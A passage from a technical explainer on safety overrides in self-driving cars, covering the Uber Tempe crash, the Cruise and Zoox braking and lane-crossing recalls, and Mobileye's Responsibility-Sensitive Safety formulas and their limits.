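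The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own records. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 s before impact and recognized an emergency at 1.2 s. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* gave these times as about 6 s and 1.3 s, and Fortune (2018) and other outlets repeated those figures.

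### From detection to impact

The car was travelling at about 20 m/s (72 km/h), the speed limit, in the right-hand through lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk, and nothing blocked the view between them. When the radar detected her, she was 107 m ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
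| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two | 2.8 to 3.9 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.1 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
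| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 46 |

The last column gives v²/2d, the constant deceleration that would have stopped the car at the point of impact, where v is the recorded speed and d is the approximate distance left. This is an idealized calculation, not an NTSB finding. For three seconds after the first detection, moderate braking would have been enough to stop the car in time.

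The software never predicted that Herzberg would walk into the car's lane, so the car did not brake. The prediction depended heavily on how the software classified her. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 5.6 m in four seconds, which is easy to recognize as crossing the road, but only 14 cm in the tenth of a second between the readings at 2.6 and 2.5 s.

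The software also did not predict by default that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) illustrates how restarting tracking can delay braking. In its highway simulations, the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception system for more than 0.4 s, and the controller treated it as new when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

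At 1.5 s before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software classified her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 s before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency. The car had slowed slightly by then, to 19.3 m/s, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

### Action suppression

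Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. It responded with "action suppression". For one second it withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the second began. What happened next depended on the situation at the end of it:

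- If the hazard had disappeared or turned out to be false, the car drove on.
- If braking within both limits could prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
- If it could not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

In a real emergency, the delay made hard braking very unlikely. It began only when the car could no longer avoid a collision within its limits, and a second later the car was much closer. In Tempe, the deceleration needed to stop rose over that second from 8.4 to 46 m/s², about five times what the car could achieve on that road. The alert therefore sounded 0.2 s before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 s before impact and braked 0.7 s after it. The car hit Herzberg at 17.4 m/s (63 km/h).

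The NTSB describes a single motion plan that the software kept updating, rather than separate behavioural and motion planners, so the relevant bound was a cap on braking rather than an order from an upper layer. The software treated this cap as a hard constraint. When no plan could satisfy it, the software relied on the operator to respond, whom the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* calls the "primary countermeasure" in such situations.

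### The case for waiting

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres. Its cars did have this problem. CityLab (2018) cites an internal report from March 2017, a year before the crash, in which the cars averaged 2 miles between "bad experiences", such as braking too hard or jerking. A former test driver told Business Insider that the car would swerve or brake hard for leaves and telephone poles.

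Needless braking can also cause crashes. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) notes that it creates a risk where there was no hazard. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argues in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (4brad) that frequent hard braking is dangerous because other drivers follow too closely. In 25 of the 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed a false alarm, but later recalls at Cruise and Zoox over hard braking suggest that Uber's worry was reasonable.

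Many sensor errors last only a moment, so a short wait can filter them out. How much danger the wait adds depends on its length and when it starts. In Tempe, Uber's one-second wait began when the car no longer had enough time to stop, and the car travelled about 19 m during it. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) simulated cars that learn by radio of vehicles hidden from view. Braking 2 s before a predicted collision prevented every crash. Braking at 1.5 s still prevented about 99%, with less risk of a false alarm, because the cars still had enough time to stop.

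A braking system can also use a shorter delay when a hazard is near. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety monitor with its own lidar and control of the brakes. The monitor normally needs evidence from several scans in a row, so that one noisy measurement does not stop the car, but it brakes immediately for an object that is close and blocks enough of the car's path. It can also act on an object's position before it has reliably estimated the object's speed, which would have been useful each time Uber's software discarded Herzberg's track.

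Templeton suggests another compromise, which is to require more certainty before the car brakes hard if someone is close behind. The NTSB accepts that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development. It objects mainly to combining the delay with a design that doesn't brake when braking could soften the impact but not prevent it.

Uber employees told Business Insider that the company had turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive on a ride planned for around April 2018. The NTSB's final report does not mention the ride.

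### Two systems, one set of brakes

The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to give one system priority if both ordered it to brake.

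This second reason is a clear example of the conflict between a planner and an override. Uber avoided the conflict by removing the override, but its own software could not do everything Volvo's system did. The NTSB concluded that this took away a layer of protection and made testing on public roads riskier.

### What braking could have achieved

When the software recognized the emergency, the car had about 22 m left. The figures below are again idealized, assuming brakes that respond instantly and a pedestrian who is still in the car's path when it arrives.

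| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 17.4 m/s |
| 7 m/s², starting 0.2 s before impact | 16.6 m/s |
| Up to 7 m/s², rising at Uber's jerk limit, starting at 1.2 s | 15.5 m/s |
| 7 m/s², starting at 1.2 s | 8 m/s |
| 9 m/s², about the most the car could achieve on that road, starting at 1.2 s | Stops after 21 m |

Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would not have stopped the car in time, but it would have cut the energy of the impact by almost four fifths. Braking at 9 m/s² might have stopped it, but a brake delay of a tenth of a second would have used up the remaining distance.

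Without the one-second delay, the software would only have started the alert and the gradual slowdown a second earlier, because it would not have braked hard for a collision it could not prevent. If Uber had dropped that rule as well, the impact speed would still have been about 15.5 m/s, because under the jerk limit the brakes needed 1.4 s to build up to a deceleration of 7 m/s², longer than the time left.

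Braking also gives a pedestrian more time to get clear. Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The system would have started braking 1.4 s before impact. In 17 of the variations, it slowed the car enough for her to get out of the way. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 4.5 m/s. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at roughly the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians.

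The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice Herzberg and respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also said Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. It did not find that Uber's software could have prevented the crash by braking 1.2 s before impact.

Perception and prediction therefore failed first, during the 4.4 s in which the car could have stopped without emergency braking. The rules on emergency braking then removed the last chance to reduce the harm.

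### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 s before impact and looked up again about 1 s before it. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash.

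It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. The investigators traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. They also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risks of road testing. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators. The company knew that people crossed away from crosswalks and trained operators to watch for them, but its software did not include crossing there among a pedestrian's possible goals.

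Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to naming the operator as the probable cause. She had completed the same route 72 times without trouble, and he considers a loss of vigilance inevitable under those conditions. The NTSB's own report supports much of his argument, since it describes people as very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, called the actions of both the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem", NDTV reported. According to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family out of court.

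### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It had shortened the one-second delay in stages and then removed it. The new software braked in an emergency even if braking could only soften the impact, and its jerk limit was raised from 5 to 20 m/s³. In the idealized calculation, braking at up to 7 m/s² under the new limit would have lowered the impact speed in Tempe to about 10 m/s.

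Uber also dealt with the earlier failures by changing the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber ran the new version on the sensor data from Tempe and reported that it recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the original impact and would have braked in time to prevent the crash.

Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority, depending on the circumstances, when both issued a brake command. Uber also put a second operator back in each car, added a camera system that sounded a chime when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

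Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. But the cars now drove at no more than 25 mph (11 m/s), and braking from that speed at 7 m/s² takes only about 9 m. The tests therefore did not show how often the new software would have braked unnecessarily at the speed the car was travelling in Tempe.

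## Cruise and Zoox: recalls over hard braking and lane crossing

Uber delayed hard braking because it feared false alarms. Four years after the Tempe crash, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, braked hard in San Francisco to avoid a collision that its software had predicted. The predicted collision did not happen, but another car hit the stopped robotaxi.

### A left turn in San Francisco

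On 3 June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi with no human driver was making an unprotected left turn, where no signal held back oncoming traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), another car was approaching at about 40 mph (18 m/s) in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph (11 m/s). The robotaxi's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner then braked hard to avoid a severe front-end collision. But the other car left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the robotaxi near its right rear corner. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Car Crash Under Review* identifies the other car as a Prius. According to the AI Incident Database, Cruise said the robotaxi was stationary when it was hit.

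The name "reflexive planner" suggests a fast layer that overrode the decision to turn when it braked, but Cruise's filing does not explain how this planner fitted in with the rest of the software.

Cruise defended the choice, writing that the software had to decide between two risks and chose the one with less potential for a serious collision, and that it was reasonable to expect a car in a right-turn lane to turn right. In their report, police put most of the blame on the Prius, for speeding in that lane. Cruise also said this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. That is a good record, but with only one event to go on, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 22,000 turns to 1 in 5 million. The count also leaves out any needless stops in mid-turn that did not end in a crash.

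The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, described the defect differently. It said the software could predict another vehicle's path incorrectly or be "insufficiently reactive to the sudden path change of a road user", according to Lincoln Daily News' *GM's Cruise recalls, revises self-driving software after crash*. The two accounts are compatible, because braking can be appropriate for the path the software predicted even if the other vehicle doesn't follow it.

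After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area they served. On 6 July it released software with better prediction, and it gradually allowed the turns again. Cruise said the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. In late August it recalled the 80 vehicles that had run the old version. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), NHTSA had suggested a recall as the way to inform the public.

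### Why stopping partway was dangerous

The two things the Prius might do called for opposite responses:

| | Robotaxi finishes the turn | Robotaxi stops partway |
|---|---|---|
| Prius turns right | They may collide in the road both are entering | The Prius has room to turn |
| Prius goes straight on | The robotaxi may get clear in time | The Prius hits the robotaxi |

A left turn across traffic is safe only if the car gets out of the oncoming lane before the next vehicle arrives. Boss's gap calculation, for example, assumed that the car would keep moving until it had crossed the junction. A car that stops halfway abandons the turn but is still in the oncoming lane.

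Suppose a robotaxi is crossing an oncoming lane at 5 m/s and has 2.5 m to go before its rear bumper is clear. If it keeps going, it clears the lane in 0.5 s. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it stops after 2.1 m, with the last 0.4 m of the car still in the lane. An oncoming car 15 m away at 18 m/s arrives in 0.8 s, so it would hit the robotaxi only if the robotaxi had braked.

Cruise's defence amounts to a comparison of expected harm. Let p be the probability that the Prius turns right, F the harm of a front-end collision and R the harm of a collision at the rear. If finishing the turn is dangerous only when the Prius turns, and stopping is dangerous only when it goes straight, then stopping is better when

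pF > (1 − p)R, or p > R / (F + R)

If a front-end collision is three times as harmful, the car should stop whenever p is above 25%. Most cars in a right-turn lane turn right, so on this reasoning Cruise has a strong case.

But the speed of the Prius also suggested that it might not turn. A right turn with a radius of 10 m at 18 m/s (40 mph) would take a sideways acceleration of about 32 m/s², more than three times what tyres can provide on a dry road. To take the corner at a manageable 8 m/s, the Prius would have had to start braking at 6 m/s² at least about 20 m before it. A car still doing 40 mph any closer than that was almost certainly not going to turn. Cruise does not give the distance at which its car braked, so it is unclear whether this clue was available in time.

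An override must therefore take into account the manoeuvre it is interrupting. IARA's rules for crosswalks include a point of no return, after which the car keeps going. Pek and Althoff's monitor accepts a stop only where the car is permitted to stand. An override that brakes based only on obstacles ahead has neither safeguard, and junctions are among the places where it is most likely to be triggered.

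### Zoox's Collision Avoidance System

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, runs a permanent second system, the Collision Avoidance System, alongside its main planner. A Zoox job advertisement, *Software Engineer* (2026), describes it as "parallel and complementary" to the main driving software. The system checks the car's intended path for imminent collisions with obstacles by processing raw sensor data with both deep learning and interpretable geometric algorithms. It also has its own motion planning, designed to respond with little delay, according to another Zoox advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*.

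Zoox (2026) describes the checking step in its safety case framework, the company's account of how it decides that its cars are safe enough. The main software plans a trajectory, and the second system uses its own perception and algorithms to determine whether that trajectory is safe to carry out or whether to intervene. In the terms used for the other designs, the second system is a safety monitor that can override. The Next Web (2026) calls this power a veto.

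The Robot Report wrote in 2022 that the main software predicted other road users' movements about eight seconds ahead and updated the predictions every tenth of a second. The second system deals only with imminent collisions, a much narrower problem, so it can use simpler methods and respond faster.

A Zoox patent, *Collision avoidance system with trajectory validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2021), describes a similar design, in which a secondary system validates the primary one and can control the vehicle to avoid a collision. The patent does not prove that Zoox's cars use this design, and it does not specify which manoeuvres the secondary system may order or what it does if the main planner is halfway through a turn.

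Zoox should at least find it easier than Uber did to decide which system controls the brakes, because it designs the whole vehicle, while Uber added its software to a finished Volvo. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that designing the whole vehicle let Zoox build in several layers of safety from the start.

### Braking with someone behind

Two crashes in April 2024, both involving test vehicles with a safety driver on board, led to Zoox's recall 25E019. Zoox told NHTSA that on 24 April, in Las Vegas, its software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist next to the car. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the car from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked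 hard, and the motorcyclist hit the vehicle from behind.

According to Claims Journal (2025), the unnecessary braking for cyclists could occur when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. The other fault involved a motorcycle or bicycle approaching rapidly.

Braking is a particularly poor response to someone approaching from behind, because it can cause the collision it is meant to prevent. Suppose a motorcyclist is 10 m behind the car and closing at 5 m/s. If the car keeps its speed, the rider has 2 s to slow down or steer past. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² and the rider does not react, they collide after 1.2 s at a closing speed of 12 m/s.

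NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox in May 2024. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that hard braking by Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Zoox had updated its test vehicles by the end of July 2024 and its driverless cars in November. It maintained that neither fault was a safety defect, because the situations were rare and the likely harm was low, but it filed the recall in March 2025 given NHTSA's position.

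Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) describes a similar problem in 1,194 vehicles, which could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. The software could mispredict the follower's path, or the sensors could lose precision because the follower was so close. The software could also react to a supposed hazard ahead, unrelated to the follower. Cruise told the regulator that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

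NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports 7,632 hard-braking events in Cruise's data and 10 crashes to which Cruise's cars contributed, or about one crash per 760 events. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user. NHTSA selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. The total therefore includes stops that may have saved someone's life, and the ratio is not a rate of false alarms.

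### Sixty-two lane crossings

Zoox's later recall concerns a bound on position. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) first describes a robotaxi that made a wide right turn on 26 August 2025, went partly into the opposite lane and stopped in front of the oncoming lane. By 5 December, Zoox had found 62 cases of its vehicles crossing a lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections, roughly four a week. None led to a collision. Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to recall 332 US vehicles over software error* reports NHTSA's warning that a car might cross the yellow centre line and drive into or stop in front of oncoming traffic.

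Zoox lists several causes: vehicles mislabelled as double-parked, unexpected changes of route, and badly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. All three are ordinary driving problems in which crossing a line or turning wide can look like a solution. A car has to cross the line to pass a double-parked van, but if the software mislabels a van that is only queuing for the lights, the same manoeuvre puts the car in the opposite lane with nowhere to go.

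The attempts to keep junctions clear show a different difficulty. A car in a junction whose exit is full can either wait and block cross traffic or squeeze into whatever space it can find. A planner with ranked limits, like Torc's, must rank staying on its side of the centre line above keeping the junction clear, at least when there is oncoming traffic. This ranking helps only if the planner predicts that the car will have to stop across the line.

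Making the centre line a hard constraint would have prevented most of these crossings. It would also have left the cars stuck behind every van that was really double-parked, and unable to move 0.4 m over the line for the pedestrian at 15 m. Zoox instead addressed the causes in two software updates, released in November and December 2025.

Zoox does not say in either recall whether the main planner or the Collision Avoidance System was responsible. The sudden braking looks like an override and the lane crossings look like ordinary planning, but either impression could be wrong. For example, the main planner can also brake hard.

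### False overrides, missed overrides and wrong actions

Whichever layer was at fault, these cases show the errors that can occur in any override. A false override is a response to a hazard that does not exist, such as braking hard for a cyclist who is not going to enter the car's path.

A missed override occurs when the car fails to act or acts too late. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) concerns a collision in Las Vegas, after which the company found that overconfident predictions could leave a car travelling above 40 mph unable to avoid a crash. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how a stopped car might lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off, because a planner cannot respond to a person the car no longer tracks.

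An override can also respond to a real danger with the wrong action. Cruise's stop in mid-turn is one example, since the speeding Prius was a real threat. Another is the fault behind Cruise's recall 23E-086 of November 2023. After a collision, Cruise's software could try to pull the car out of traffic when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after most minor crashes, but NHTSA quotes the company's explanation that the software could also attempt it after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

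Engineers cannot easily reduce all these errors together. Imagine a safety monitor that gives every scene a danger score and brakes when the score passes a threshold. Harmless scenes score 0 on average and real emergencies score 3, but sensor noise spreads the scores around each average with a standard deviation of 1. Out of a million scenes, 100 are real emergencies. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the results are:

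| Readings averaged | Threshold | False overrides | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 66,800 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,350 | 50 |
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 84 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 2 |

When an override depends on a single reading, raising the threshold prevents some false overrides but also means missing more emergencies. Emergencies are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless scenes produces far more false overrides than real ones, which gives designers a reason to set the threshold high.

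Averaging four independent readings halves the noise and improves both figures. But at ten readings a second, this takes an extra 0.3 s, and a car at 15 m/s travels 4.5 m in that time. Uber's one-second delay was a more harmful version of the same tradeoff. The gain is also smaller in practice because consecutive readings are not independent. For example, a cyclist waiting beside a crosswalk looks much the same in all four.

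A second system working in parallel has a similar effect. Suppose the main planner misses one emergency in 1,000 and the collision checker misses one in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same emergency only once in 100,000 emergencies. But either system can brake unnecessarily, so their false alarms add up.

Their failures may well be related. Zoox's system has its own perception software, but the company's description suggests that it uses the same sensors as the main planner. In June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard while trying to steer away. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) attributes the incident to software that might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Smoke could also degrade the sensor data for both systems at once.

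Giving an override more actions involves another trade-off. An override that can only brake would still hit the pedestrian at 15 m. Letting it steer as well might avoid that collision, but the car could swerve into a cyclist in the next lane. In the Cruise crash, the best response may have been to keep going or speed up, but an override would need very reliable predictions to do that safely.

Better perception and prediction can reduce both false and missed overrides, and Cruise said its updates for the two braking recalls improved prediction. But the published evidence covers only false overrides. NHTSA closed its investigations of Cruise and Zoox partly because company data showed fewer hard-braking incidents after the updates. A higher threshold for overriding would also have reduced those incidents, and NHTSA's closing summaries give no figures for missed emergencies.

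Zoox's framework accounts for part of this problem. Its main measure is the estimated number of miles per collision, injury or death. Zoox accepts that this measure is not enough for rare situations in which a car has to avoid a collision, because they barely affect the average. An update that prevented many minor rear-end crashes could therefore look like a success even if it also made the car slightly less likely to detect a child running into the road. So Zoox also keeps a separate set of simulated emergencies, in which its robotaxi must do at least as well as a normal human driver before new software goes on the road.

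## Mobileye: a safe-distance formula above both layers

Several of the Cruise and Zoox recalls involved cars that braked for collisions their software had wrongly predicted. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has proposed a safety rule that relies less on prediction. The rule restricts the car's acceleration based on the worst case within assumed limits on how other road users behave. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It applies to the final driving command, whichever planner produced it.

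RSS turns five pieces of ordinary driving advice into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if someone fails to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

### The following distance

Suppose one car is following another. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard while the rear car is speeding up. The rear car keeps accelerating for a response time ρ and then brakes to a stop. To avoid a collision, the gap must cover the distance the rear car travels while responding, plus its braking distance, minus the front car's braking distance:

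d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and a is the rear car's highest acceleration during the response time. b_min is the gentlest braking the rule allows the rear car, and b_max is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

For example, one car follows another, both at 15 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². At full acceleration, the rear car covers 7.75 m while responding and reaches 16 m/s. It then needs 16² / (2 × 4) = 32 m to stop, while the front car stops in 15² / (2 × 8) ≈ 14.1 m. The gap must be at least 7.75 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 25.7 m, or about 1.7 s of travel at 15 m/s.

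RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. If two cars side by side can each accelerate towards the other at 1.5 m/s² for 0.5 s, and then slow their sideways movement at the same rate, each moves 0.375 m, so they need 0.75 m between them, plus a small allowance for normal wobble.

### The proper response

A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both along the road and sideways. A car alongside in the next lane is not dangerous as long as the sideways distance is safe. If it drifts too close, both cars must stop moving towards each other. If the self-driving car instead gets too close to the car ahead in its lane, it may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this the proper response.

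Suppose the behavioural planner's command is to hurry towards an exit, and the motion planner's trajectory accelerates the car at 1 m/s². The gap to the car in front then shrinks to 25 m. RSS still allows the trajectory for the next 0.5 s, but after that it requires the car to brake at 4 m/s² or harder, regardless of the exit. If the planners don't produce a trajectory that complies, a safety monitor has to apply the brakes.

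When several road users are nearby, the software computes a limit for each and applies the strictest. These limits are compatible partly because RSS never requires a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a car to accelerate away from a tailgater, but this could conflict with the need to brake for the car ahead.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, warns that proper responses can be quite harsh, so the planner should normally stay well inside the limits. Mobileye's 2017 planner chose among about 10,000 combinations of goals, such as which lane to be in and which car to follow. It made a new decision every 0.1 s, each based on a trajectory about 10 s long. But RSS works with any planner. It leaves the planner to find a path, whereas Pek and Althoff's monitor keeps a verified fallback manoeuvre ready.

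### When avoiding a crash means crossing a line

The fifth rule applies when someone else fails to respond properly. In the paper's example, another car drifts into the self-driving car's lane from the side. The other car should stop drifting, but if it doesn't, the self-driving car must brake, move away, or both, provided a "legal" evasive manoeuvre exists.

A legal manoeuvre must avoid the collision and end the danger, assuming the other road user carries on as before. It must also respect the car's duties to everyone else and stay within set limits on braking and sideways acceleration. Lane lines, stop lines and speed limits are not part of the definition.

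In the earlier example of the pedestrian 15 m ahead, the car has to move 0.9 m sideways, which takes it over the lane line. If its sideways acceleration is limited to 1.5 m/s² and it doesn't brake, it can move only 0.75 m in the second before it reaches the pedestrian. If it also brakes at 6 m/s², it has almost 1.4 s and can move about 1.4 m. RSS would therefore require the car to brake and cross the line if the space beyond it is clear. But a motion planner that treats the line as a hard constraint will never produce this manoeuvre. To comply with RSS, developers have to make the line a soft constraint or let another component replace the plan.

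Collision avoidance also takes precedence over traffic rules. Under RSS, a green light gives a driver priority over traffic that has a red one, but the driver must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough distance to do so. A behavioural planner's decision to go on green is therefore subject to RSS.

However, the fifth rule covers only manoeuvres that avoid the collision altogether. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead, on a road where cars have priority, and the car can neither stop in time nor swerve far enough. As written, the definitions do not require it to brake, although braking at 6 m/s² would lower the impact speed from 15 to about 11.4 m/s. Developers using RSS would have to add that requirement themselves. Uber's software had a similar flaw, because it would not brake hard just to soften an impact.

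### What the proof covers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following the rules will never hit another from behind, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. The proof is by induction. The car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. They also prove that if everyone follows the full set of rules, nobody collides. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that RSS prevents collisions along the road, but did not confirm this for sideways collisions.

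The guarantee does not stop other people from hitting the car. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if the driver behind speeds up and the driver in front brakes. The guarantee also does not cover broken brakes, software bugs or sensor errors.

The RSS guarantee also depends on assumptions about people the car cannot see. If the car had to allow for every possible hidden road user, it could hardly enter a junction beside a building. RSS therefore lets it assume that hidden vehicles keep to reasonable speeds and that nobody will dash out from behind a parked car. The guarantee does not cover a child who does so, even if the car does everything RSS requires.

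*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies another limitation. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. If the rear car brakes harder, the two can collide partway through braking even when the gap satisfies the formula. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². Ignoring the response time, the formula requires a gap of 8.3 m. But the rear car gains 10 m on the front car in the first two seconds, so the cars would collide even with a gap of 9 m. The paper adds a second formula for such cases.

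### Choosing the numbers

The most serious criticism of RSS is that its safety depends on the values someone chooses for braking and response time. Changing one value at a time in the example with two cars at 15 m/s gives very different distances:

| Change | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 38.1 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 15.0 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 39.8 m |
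| Rear car is on snow and brakes at 2 m/s² | 57.7 m |

If both cars are on snow and can brake at only 2 m/s², the minimum gap is just 15.5 m, because the front car also takes a long way to stop. The danger comes when the front car has more grip. Koopman and colleagues describe a car braking on a cleared strip of road while the one behind, slightly to the side, slides on ice. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculated distances from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each could brake, so no single value works in all conditions.

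The usual reply is that the parameters are meant to be adjustable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different values for wet or icy roads and want regulators to set them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as a way for each society to balance safety against usefulness. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses values chosen to match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, these values give a gap of about 48 m, while those in the two-car example would give 69 m.

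Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as a flat, dry road or an icy hill, and proving safety within each. The car then has to recognize which category it is in. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded their work.

Adjusting the values can help a great deal, at least in simulation. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers behind a car that braked hard to a stop. One controller kept RSS-based limits for a dry road whatever the weather, and it succeeded in only half of its 18 runs on snow. Its gap was usually large enough, but it braked and steered harder than the snow allowed and slid out of its lane. Another controller adjusted its limits to the road surface and visibility, and succeeded every time. Even badly chosen limits were much better than none, since a third controller without RSS-based limits succeeded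 in only 5.6% of its runs.

### When the sensors are wrong

RSS can only respond to what the car detects. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours of driving, counting both missed dangers and false ones. Testing for this directly would take about a billion hours of recordings. They propose three separate sensing systems instead, with the car accepting whatever at least two of them report. If each system makes each kind of error with probability at most p, the combined probability of an error is at most

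6cp²

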